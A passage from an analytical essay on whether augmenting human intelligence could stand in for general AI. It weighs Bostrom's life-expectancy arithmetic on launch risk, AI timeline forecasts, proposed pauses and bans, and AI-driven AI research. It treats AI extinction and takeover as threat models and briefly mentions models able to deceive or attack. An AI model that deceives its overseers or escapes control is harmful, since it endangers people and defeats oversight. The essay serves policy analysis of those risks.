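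That indifference matches how little these results do for ageing, abundance or space. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, and it may. But a proof that an idealised fluid can reach infinite speed does not improve aeroplanes, and no patient's treatment depends on the Riemann Hypothesis. The most likely exception is OpenAI's October disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve a certain kind of problem. The disproof might eventually lead to faster software in many fields, including computational biology, but so far it has only reopened the question of how fast such problems can be solved.

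AI's record in biology is much thinner. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed much less than the announcement suggested. Infobae reports a similar dispute in mathematics, in which Alpöge and his colleague Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI denies this. It is hard to tell how much of either discovery the AI made.

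An enzyme system is also a long way from a treatment. The result most relevant to ageing is still the redesign of Yamanaka's proteins by OpenAI and Retro Biosciences.

| What AI has done | Goal it bears on | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proved the Riemann Hypothesis and hundreds of other results | None directly | Any use in medicine or engineering |
| Disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Possibly all three, through faster software | A practical method |
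| Helped to study an enzyme system | Ageing, distantly | A treatment, and agreement on who found what |
| Redesigned proteins that make old cells more youthful | Ageing | Evidence in patients |
| Controlled robots in unfamiliar homes | Abundance, and later space | Speed and reliability |
| Written code and done research on AI | All three, if it leads to much better AI | A clear increase in the speed of development |

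### AI that improves AI

The last row of the table matters most to people who expect AI to transform everything quickly. If AI speeds up research on AI, the next version will be better at that research, and so on. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* guesses that about half of recent progress in AI has come from better software rather than more computing power. It estimates that software progress might become ten times as fast once AI can do all of the research. This could be prevented by the need for experiments that use a lot of computing power, the need to train each new model from scratch, or a growing shortage of good ideas, though the presentation does not present any of these as decisive.

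AI systems have become better at research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether they could reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they did so well that the test was no longer useful. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

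Anthropic's own figures are less dramatic. It reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, based on ratings by its own models. Yet it found no sustained doubling in its pace of development. This isn't surprising, because if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also judged the feedback from better AI to faster AI research to be weak. Amodei may be right that progress has sped up, but if so, the increase must be recent or smaller than his wording suggests.

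Open-ended research also seems harder for AI than problems with a definite answer. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Kirgis's team repeated one of the projects with a different company's model and got a similar outcome.

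Two projects are a small sample, and newer models have appeared since. But the projects are more like the work of curing ageing than solving mathematics problems is. Researchers on ageing have to decide which experiments are worth doing, notice when a result means less than it seems to, and change the plan. A mathematician who poses a well-known conjecture has already done much of this for the AI. Able people will still have a large role if AI remains poor at such judgement, and augmentation would make them better at it. Their role will shrink quickly if AI improves at judgement as fast as it did at proofs.

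### Cyborg horses

Yudkowsky and Soares firmly reject the idea that augmented people could even keep up with AI. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they argue from the order in which technologies arrive, comparing cyborg horses with cars. They accept that a cyborg horse could in principle match the fastest racing car, but say engineers would have built that car long before, even if work on the horse had begun two to twenty years before the Model T, the first mass-market car. Improving an animal is much more constrained than designing a machine from scratch, and they think the same is true of improving a brain.

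They apply this to the popular hope that brain implants will let people merge with computers. Screens and keyboards already carry information in and out of the brain quite efficiently. An implant that did much better would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing thoughts and skills, which requires an understanding of the brain that scientists don't have. Even if they gained it and a person could control ten computers by thought alone, an AI might control a million, ten thousand times as fast. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a partial understanding of how brains store knowledge might give AI researchers useful ideas before biologists could complete the implant.

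Their argument is strong where the two sides compete directly, as in business, hacking or war. A person who takes a week to respond to a plan loses if the other side has revised it a thousand times by then. The argument is weaker for a shared project such as curing ageing, where both sides would have to wait for the same trials. The comparison with horses omits this delay because a race doesn't involve waiting.

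Alpöge's work with Claude suggests another possibility, in which a person gives direction and AI does most of the rest. A more able person might give better direction. But Alpöge was already an exceptional mathematician, and Claude outpaced him near the end, so the advantage of having a person involved may not last long enough for anyone to raise a generation of more able people.

Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion about horses and cars applies only if nobody restrains AI. In a world that had stopped short of general AI, augmented people would only have to solve problems faster than unaugmented people, not faster than a general AI.

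## How long augmentation would take and what the wait costs

Even with a reliable method of augmentation, an augmented child would have to grow up before she could make discoveries. People who chose this path over general AI would wait decades for its first results, and many of them would die of old age before then. Whether that wait is acceptable depends on how long it is, how dangerous AI is, and whose lives count.

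### From the laboratory to the first discoveries

One sceptic of the biological route expects clinics to need 15 to 30 years before they can offer strong genetic augmentation on a large scale. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, plus time to do the research. The sceptic puts the total at 40 to 50 years or more. The first two stages alone add up to 35 to 50 years, so a 50-year total leaves no time for research if the clinics need the full 30 years.

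Benson-Tilsen allows a little less time for childhood. In a *FAQ* on whether general AI is coming too soon for genetic methods to help, he accepts a built-in delay of at least 15 or 20 years while the children grow up. Von Neumann was publishing mathematics at 19, so 20 years is reasonable for a theorist. Someone who runs clinical trials also needs long practical training, so 25 years or more is a safer guess for ageing research.

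The research stage is the hardest to predict because a cure for ageing might take one round of human testing or five, and each round takes about ten years at the present pace.

| Stage | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics can offer strong augmentation widely | 15 years | 30 years |
| The children grow up and train | 15 years | 25 years |
| They develop and test treatments for ageing | 10 years | 50 years |
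| Total | 40 years | 105 years |

Money would shorten the first stage more than the others, but it could not make children grow up faster. If each augmented child cost $100,000, roughly the price of IVF with a surrogate mother today, $1 trillion a year would pay for 10 million children, about as many as are now born in China each year. Augmenting the 260,000 to 420,000 people who might be needed to produce 100,000 publishing researchers would cost $26 billion to $42 billion.

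Benson-Tilsen also thinks the first stage already has strong support, because geneticists, fertility doctors and stem cell biologists are developing the component technologies for their own reasons, and parents who want healthy children would pay for almost the same technology that raises intelligence. He argues that nobody has to test the whole process from embryo to adult before using it, because billions of living people show which genes go with high intelligence.

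That argument works well for moderate gains but is weak for a target of 7 SDs, because nobody alive has reached that level. If regulators waited for the first small group to reach age 20 before allowing large-scale use, the faster case would take 60 years instead of 40. They would have good reason to wait, because a mistake that appeared only in adulthood would affect everyone born in the meantime.

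### What a method for adults would change

A method that worked on adults would remove the wait for enhanced children to grow up, and trained biologists could use it and return to their research. If such a method took 20 years to develop and the first round of trials took ten, treatments for ageing could arrive in 30 years.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that adult methods would be ready so soon. Each test of a new treatment on an adult brain may take a year to produce a result. Volunteers get better at intelligence tests with practice, which makes small gains from the treatment hard to detect. A successful treatment might also take years to show its full effect, because the person would have to develop new ways of thinking. Animal experiments are little help except for checking safety, since no test of animal intelligence carries over well to humans.

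These delays come one after another. For brain implants, he expects that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take several years, and reaching the million connections he thinks necessary would require at least two such increases. He concludes that adult augmentation would probably take decades too, unless a government funded a project like the Manhattan Project that could run many experiments at once. He says he would probably leave his own work to join such a project.

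It would make sense to fund both routes. The genetic route has a known waiting time and better evidence, while the adult route has a small chance of saving twenty years, which matters a great deal to anyone over 50.

### The value of arriving ten years sooner

If nobody restrains AI, augmentation will probably come too late. Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic methods are almost useless against AI risk if AGI arrives within 15 years. He argues for working on them anyway because it is uncertain when AGI will arrive.

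He gives an example in which AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and augmented people make the world safe in either 40 or 50 years. The chance that AGI has not arrived by then is 13 per cent (0.95⁴⁰) after 40 years and 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰) after 50. Speeding up augmentation by ten years cuts the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the same speed-up cuts the risk by only about 1 point.

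The example assumes that AGI kills everyone whenever it arrives first, and that augmented people remove the danger completely. Even so, it makes a fair case for spending more on augmentation, because cutting the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point is worth a lot of money. It gives much weaker support to the claim that augmentation can replace AI, because on the milder of his two assumptions, AGI still arrives before year 40 about 87 per cent of the time.

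A ban would change those odds if governments could make it last. Benson-Tilsen points out that extending a pause by a year helps as much as bringing the long-term solution forward by a year. The main harm of waiting would then be that people died of ordinary causes before anyone could save them.

### Bostrom's case for the operation

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that anyone who wants to hold back superintelligence has to count these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will soon be fatal.

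His calculation takes the person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by what it does for people who exist now. He gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounding. With superintelligence, he assumes a cure for ageing that gives them an average of 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

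(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make AI safer. Each year of delay costs the lives of some people who would otherwise have had 1,400 years, but it also lowers the risk for everyone who is still alive. The best delay is:

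t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of extinction from launching today, r is the rate at which safety research lowers it, m₀ is the current yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting brings no net benefit. The table applies this formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay from a 20% risk | From a 50% risk | From an 80% risk | Risk left after the delay |
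|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 18 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

Very slow safety research favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk very little, and very fast research does so because a short wait is enough. Someone who starts from a 50 per cent risk that falls by 5 per cent a year would launch after nine years, still with a 32 per cent chance of killing everybody.

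Most of these delays are far too short for augmented researchers to make AI safe before it is launched, which would take about 40 years. The formula gives a delay close to that only if launching now is almost certain to be fatal and ordinary safety research makes very slow progress. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay is about 36 years. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the risk is roughly that high and progress roughly that slow, so their plan is consistent with Bostrom's arithmetic, although he is on the other side of the debate.

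In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best time to pause is near the end of development. Researchers can then test the finished system directly and use it to help with safety work, so a pause of a few months at that stage may be more useful than a pause of years earlier on. He therefore advises moving quickly to that stage and then slowing down.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom recognises that a treatment for ageing would weaken the case for hurrying. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait for AGI as would die in less than ten years at today's death rate, because the rate would be about a tenth of today's for the last 45 years. With a starting yearly death risk of 1 in 40, the share of people now alive who would live to see the launch would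 rise from 29 per cent to 79 per cent.

Even if the treatment arrived after the decision to launch AGI, a reliable prospect of it would raise people's life expectancy without AGI, and so raise what they would lose if the launch failed. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough could come from specialised AI or ordinary medicine, more plausibly if AGI is still several decades away. He expects nothing so large to happen quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people.

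Bostrom's paper models eight schedules of safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely other research is to extend lives in the next 20 to 40 years. Several readers wanted much more on this. One called such research the most reasonable alternative to building superintelligence, and another suggested that very able human researchers might extend lives by centuries.

### The same calculation with augmented researchers

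Bostrom does not calculate what augmentation would do to his 97 per cent, but his simplest model is easy to extend. Suppose people decide against general AI, and augmented researchers produce the same rejuvenating medicine after *T* years. Until then, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at 1 in 40. Life expectancy on this path is:

40 × (1 − e^(−T/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−T/40)

In the formula, e^(−T/40) is the share of people now alive who survive until the treatment arrives. The first half counts the years people live before then, and the second half counts the 1,400 years that survivors can expect afterwards. Launching AI today gives people now alive longer lives only if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than the total.

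| Years until rejuvenation | Share of people who live to get it | Life expectancy | Launching AI now gives longer lives if its risk is below | The same, if augmentation has a 30% chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47% | 682 years | 51% | 83% |
| 40 | 37% | 540 years | 61% | 86% |
| 50 | 29% | 430 years | 69% | 89% |
| 100 | 8% | 152 years | 89% | 95% |

A dependable 50-year route to rejuvenation therefore lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to 69 per cent, and a method that worked on adults and achieved rejuvenation in 30 years would lower it to 51 per cent. If the 50-year route has only a 30 per cent chance of working, the acceptable risk rises to 89 per cent, so reliability matters as much as speed. For people now alive, a 30 per cent chance of success in 30 years is worth less than certain success in 50.

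In every row, someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would launch it and someone who thinks the chance is 99 per cent would wait, so augmentation changes the decision only for people whose estimates fall in between.

Those in between could also choose a short pause. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, launching after nine years gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, more than any row of the table. Augmentation does better when AI is very dangerous and safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 80 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, even the best launch date gives only about 310 years. A 50-year augmentation programme would give a longer life expectancy if it had at least a 70 per cent chance of success.

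### How crude the model is

The assumption of a constant death rate distorts the result most. If 1 person in 40 died each year, the world would lose about 200 million people a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive now are fairly young and will not die for decades. At today's death rates and with the world's actual mix of ages, roughly 45 per cent of people alive now would survive another 50 years and 70 per cent another 30. The highest acceptable risk would then be a little over 50 per cent for a 50-year wait and a little under 30 per cent for a 30-year wait, instead of 69 and 51 per cent. The simple formula therefore exaggerates how many of them would die during a wait of 30 or 50 years for augmentation. It understates the number for the hundred-year postponement that Hänni favours, because hardly anyone now alive would survive that long.

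The model also gives AI an unfair advantage by assuming that it cures ageing on the day it launches. If the cure took ten years, in line with the slower end of Amodei's forecast, the 69 per cent would fall to about 61. Ordinary medicine would presumably also improve during a 50-year wait, which strengthens the case for waiting. However, the model leaves out wars, pandemics and other disasters that might occur in that time, which would weaken the case. It also assumes that everyone gets the treatment at once, whoever invents it, though poorer countries might wait much longer.

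Many people also care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3 per cent a year in several of his models. In the simple choice between launching AI now and never launching it, that rate reduces the acceptable risk from 97 to 44 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years then count for little. If augmented researchers were certain to deliver a cure in 50 years, the acceptable risk would fall only slightly further, to 41 per cent. People who discount the future this much have less reason to gamble on AI, but they also gain almost nothing from augmentation.

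Apart from discounting, the thousandth year of life may be worth less than the fiftieth. Few people would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom adjusts for this using a typical figure from health economics. In the simplest model, without discounting, the adjustment lowers the acceptable risk only to about 93 per cent, because 1,400 years is much longer than 40.

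### The old and the young

Old and young people have sharply conflicting interests, which an average hides. An American aged 80 has about nine years left and would not live to see a treatment that arrives in 50 years. Launching AI today would increase her life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing her was below 99 per cent. A 20-year-old American has about a three in four chance of reaching 70. If rejuvenation were certain to arrive by then, launching AI today would increase her life expectancy only if that risk was below about 20 per cent.

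Bostrom points out this divergence, which also applies to people who are ill or very poor and so have less to lose. He suggests that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should want superintelligence sooner than his main models imply. People also care about relatives of other generations. A grandmother might accept an earlier death to spare her grandchildren a 20 per cent risk, while the grandchildren might accept some risk to save her. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, but they may not, because a grandchild who dies early loses far more years than a grandmother does.

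### Objections to the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of the person-affecting view. Bostrom built much of his reputation on concern for people who might live in the far future, but he leaves them out of his paper and defers an analysis from the other perspective to later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom promote a reckless policy while remaining free to disown it, and he worries about politicians reading the paper. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but readers may well remember the surgical comparison better than the disclaimer.

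Häggström also argues that the models measure how long and how well people live instead of what they want. Most people care about what happens after they die. He expects that if they were offered a chance of living to 1,000 in exchange for a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030, the typical answer would be incredulous and rude. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since societies spend very little on trying to extend lives by centuries. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

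Another critic pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as a plan to kill 97 per cent of people for certain and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Nearly everybody would find the second plan monstrous. Yet the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the second plan is certain to leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable, only to show when life expectancy rises. He added that deliberate killing may be wrong for reasons that do not apply to letting technology advance.

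He defends the arithmetic but concedes that life expectancy alone can't decide the question. Other readers objected that the models include no outcome worse than death, although a badly made AI, or people who controlled a powerful one, could keep others alive in misery. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk by an amount nobody knows how to estimate.

Even a modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer delay. One reader proposed letting people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those who might come after them. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, that sacrifice would extend the delay from nine years to about 22 and halve the remaining risk, from 32 to 16 per cent. That is still too short to raise and train augmented researchers, though it might be long enough for a method that works on adults.

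### Counting everyone who may ever live

On the impersonal view, the value of a choice depends on what it does for everyone who may ever live, so extinction is far worse than the deaths of the people it kills. Bostrom took this approach in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which his later paper summarises as arguing that even very long delays in technology can be best if they lower existential risk.

On the impersonal view, a tiny improvement in safety can outweigh a long delay because the future could be so large. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A 50-year delay would lose one part in 20 million of that future, whereas cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain one part in 100, or 10 million years. At today's rate, about 3 billion people would die during the delay. On this view, their deaths are a terrible loss, but the improvement in safety would outweigh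 it.

Many people will find this conclusion as hard to accept as the 97 per cent. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom values a cut of one millionth of a percentage point in existential risk at more than 100 million human lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that the idea of politicians taking that figure literally made him extremely uneasy, and he now says the same about Bostrom's more recent paper. Followed strictly, the 2013 view permits an enormous sacrifice of people now alive, and the more recent one does the same to future generations. Someone who gives weight to both views would accept a longer delay than Bostrom's models recommend, but would still want to know what the extra years would achieve.

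Waiting may not be safer, because humanity could destroy itself in other ways in the meantime. Suppose AI launched today has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction, and augmented people could build it in 50 years with a 5 per cent risk. If all other dangers carried a combined risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity's chance of survival would be about 90 per cent with the wait and 80 per cent without it. Waiting would lower the chance of survival if those other dangers exceeded about 1 in 290 a year.

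This comparison applies to people who want augmented humans to build AI later. Replacing AI permanently is more demanding, because the risk from other dangers would keep accumulating. At a constant extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, a negligible part of a billion years. Bostrom expects a well-aligned superintelligence to reduce such dangers, for example by countering new biological weapons and helping to prevent wars. Augmented people who never built one would have to reduce these dangers just as much without its help.

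## Whether AI could be held back for long enough

Augmentation can replace general AI only as long as nobody builds general AI. If someone builds it in 2035 and it is dangerous, the first augmented children will be too young to prevent the harm. If it is safe, it will probably be working on ageing and abundance long before they grow up. Augmentation might take 40 to 50 years, so people would have to do without general AI until some time between 2066 and 2076.

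### Forecasts of general AI

As of July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. If the yearly chance of building one were constant, that date would imply a chance of about 10 per cent a year, and only about a 1 per cent chance that general AI was still unbuilt in 2066.

A panel of experts is much more sceptical. Its median estimate in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) is an 80 per cent chance that general AI will exist before 2100, with 2050 as the median date if it does. Together these imply about a 40 per cent chance of general AI by 2050. If the remaining 40 points are spread evenly over the rest of the century, the chance that nobody has built it is 47 per cent in 2066 and 39 per cent in 2076.

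Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The panel's general AI has to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the Metaculus question is about a system that passes a fixed list of tests. The institute also says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, starting from the 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, it would take about two and a half years for AI to be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year. The trend may not continue, and AI that can do long tasks may not be able to do every kind of work. Even so, without a pause, augmentation would have close to an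 even chance of arriving first only on the panel's forecast.

### An extra year or two

The slowdowns that AI companies proposed in 2026 are far shorter than augmentation needs. In September Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, but that today's models give safety researchers plenty to study. He wants companies to spend longer on safety without halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

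Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is about 1/350 of 40 years. Smaller experiments continue during that time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

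The table shows what longer pauses would achieve, assuming that a pause starts now and stops all progress, and that general AI has the same chance of arriving in each year after the pause ends.

| Length of pause | Chance that AI is still unbuilt after 40 years, at 5% a year | The same, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.5% |
| 2 years | 14% | 1.8% |
| 10 years | 21% | 4% |
| 20 years | 36% | 12% |
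| 30 years | 60% | 35% |

These figures are probably too favourable. During a pause, engineers would keep improving chips and theorists would keep having ideas, so AI might advance faster afterwards than it did before.

Amodei gives three reasons against a full pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-year pause by the US alone would use up the lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Augmentation could weaken Amodei's second reason, because people would lose less by giving up AI if they could get the same cures another way.

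OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". Under that rule, augmenting people would allow more powerful AI instead of replacing it. The limit would also be hard to define. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, predicts that weak AI systems will be better than people at some things and worse at others, so no single point marks human level.

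### A ban that lasts for decades

Yudkowsky and Soares want much more than a slowdown. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds superintelligence, everybody on Earth will most likely die. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they propose that an international authority monitor every large collection of advanced AI chips. They suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, because nobody knows how much computing power is safe. They would also make it illegal to publish research that makes AI more powerful or efficient, and they want participating countries to be ready to destroy an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails.

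Computing power is concentrated enough for such a ban to start with two governments. The US has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). But controlling chips becomes less effective as AI methods improve. If better methods halved the required computing power every year, a project that now needs a tenth of the world's capacity would need a ten-thousandth after ten years. The ban on research is meant to prevent such improvements, but it is harder to enforce than the controls on chips.

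*HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in huge training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Benson-Tilsen hopes that governments could ban Red research, because inspectors can detect a large data centre by its chips, heat and electricity use. Blue research needs only conversation and ordinary computers, so he doubts that governments could ban it.

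Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over decades. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that someone would build general AI despite the ban, the ban would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting 40 years. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 1 in 380.

Governments had done far less by the end of November 2026. Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June giving the US government 30 days to review the most powerful American models before their release. In September the White House agreed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued a voluntary accord that favours independent evaluators inside AI companies. None of these measures limits how capable AI may become. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Trump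 has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the law Amodei is asking them for would control the pace of AI development without stopping it.

The US and China agreed in 2024 not to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, but neither had to give up a profitable industry to do so. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Anthropic made a similar comparison in June, pointing out that an AI training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

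Perhaps the most encouraging precedent is the restriction of heritable gene editing, though it is awkward for supporters of augmentation because such editing is one possible way to enhance people. Many countries forbid it, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison after his experiment. But AI may be harder to hold back because far more money is at stake in it than in edited babies. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026.

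### Benson-Tilsen's reply to "too soon"

Benson-Tilsen first argues that nobody should be confident that general AI will come soon. He rejects, for example, forecasts that put the chance above 80 per cent within 15 years. He thinks today's models learned most of their skills by imitating enormous amounts of human work, need far more examples than people do, and are poor at producing good new concepts. He doesn't expect AI that writes code to help much in finding the concepts he thinks are missing.

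A mathematical result from 2026 weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. Claude supplied key steps of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with no existing proof to imitate, but an expert chose the approach and the problem was already well defined.

How much uncertainty about when general AI will arrive helps the case for augmentation depends on what people are uncertain about. If general AI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years and the yearly chance is constant, the chance that it will still be unbuilt after 40 years is only 9 per cent. But if AI researchers are equally likely to be nearly there, with a 20 per cent chance of success each year, or to lack some basic idea, with a 1 per cent chance each year, general AI has a 55 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years and a 33 per cent chance of taking more than 40. Benson-Tilsen's doubts are about missing ideas, so they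 give augmentation a better chance than a single median date suggests.

He also thinks a pause without a longer-term plan will eventually fail, like bailing water out of a leaking boat without patching the hull. Augmentation is one of the few such plans he sees, since more able people might solve alignment, find a way to keep a ban in force or remove the reasons for wanting AI. He calls such a possibility an "out", a card player's term for a card that could still win a losing hand.

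This is a good reason to start early if the pause will be long. It matters little to Amodei, who would use the time for safety research on existing models and thinks a year or two of it would make a big difference. Augmentation is a way out only for people who think today's researchers will fail even with more time.

His third answer is that bringing augmentation forward by ten years is worthwhile even if AI will probably come first. If general AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, doing so reduces extinction risk by about 1 percentage point. The reduction peaks at about 8 points when the yearly chance is around 2 per cent, and falls to about 0.01 points when it is 20 per cent.

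If augmentation had only a 30 per cent chance of working and AI a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the 1 percentage point would shrink to 0.15. With 8 billion people alive, that is still equivalent to saving 12 million lives. Augmentation may not cost much, either. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic augmentation technically possible within five or ten years, though the children would still have to grow up.

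### Would augmentation slow AI down?

In the faster case, augmented people reach adulthood 30 years from now, and their treatments for ageing arrive ten years later. Unaugmented people would therefore have to hold AI back for at least the first 30 of those 40 years. During those 30 years, augmentation could affect AI only through what people expect augmentation to achieve.

Those expectations could slow AI development or speed it up. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that abundance from human ingenuity would weaken the motive to build AGI and deprive people who wanted it for other reasons of their best public excuse. A credible plan might have some of this effect before any abundance arrived. He doesn't expect the effect to be large, because many people who work on AI want money, power or status. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that AI developers might instead hurry to finish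 before augmented people could replace or stop them, and that governments might speed up AI if a rival country was augmenting its population and not sharing the method.

Once augmented people grew up, they might see the danger of AGI more clearly. Benson-Tilsen compares it to the danger of a needle that has just been in someone with HIV. Nobody can see the virus, but anyone who understands infection will pull their arm away. He thinks abler researchers would feel the same immediate fear of AGI. If many obviously brilliant people refused to build it, others would also find it harder to dismiss critics as not understanding the technology.

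The behaviour of today's ablest people gives only limited support to this hope. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. But Amodei and Altman also warn of catastrophe, and their companies keep building more powerful models. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk, and concluded that intelligence may have surprisingly little to do with choosing the right problems. Some of these people may disagree about the danger, but then augmented people might not agree with Benson-Tilsen either.

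### Or speed it up?

Augmentation would also produce better AI researchers. Blue research would gain more than most work because it is more limited by a shortage of hard ideas, and it is also the research a ban is least able to stop. The people enforcing a ban would gain less, because persuading the public and negotiating treaties depend mainly on patience and legwork. Benson-Tilsen worries that AI researchers could eventually outpace regulators, as film pirates often do. Red research needs fewer new ideas, but the companies doing it have the money to recruit the most gifted people.

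Safety research might not keep up with work on making AI more capable. Capability researchers can try thousands of things in parallel and quickly see what works. Benson-Tilsen thinks that many important alignment problems will appear only in a finished AGI, and that each insight depends on earlier ones, so extra people are harder to use. Speeding up both kinds of research equally would not change which result came first. If unsafe general AI were 20 years of research away and a safe version 30, doubling the speed of all research would bring the unsafe one in 10 years and the safe one in 15.

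Augmented people might also create false confidence. A close community of unusually gifted people could share the same mistakes and do less to correct one another. If they announced that they knew how to build AI safely, both they and the public might believe it because of their intelligence.

Nobody knows which effects would be stronger, but the timing limits how much they matter at first. If a ban has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and augmented adults double or halve that chance from year 30, the ban has a 60 per cent chance of lasting 40 years at the doubled rate and 70 per cent at the halved rate, compared with 67 per cent without them. The difference is much larger over the next 40 years. A ban still in place at year 40 would have a 45 per cent chance of lasting that long again at the higher rate and 82 per cent at the lower one. Anyone who wants augmented people to replace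 AI permanently therefore has to care a great deal about what those people would think of AI.

### The narrow range

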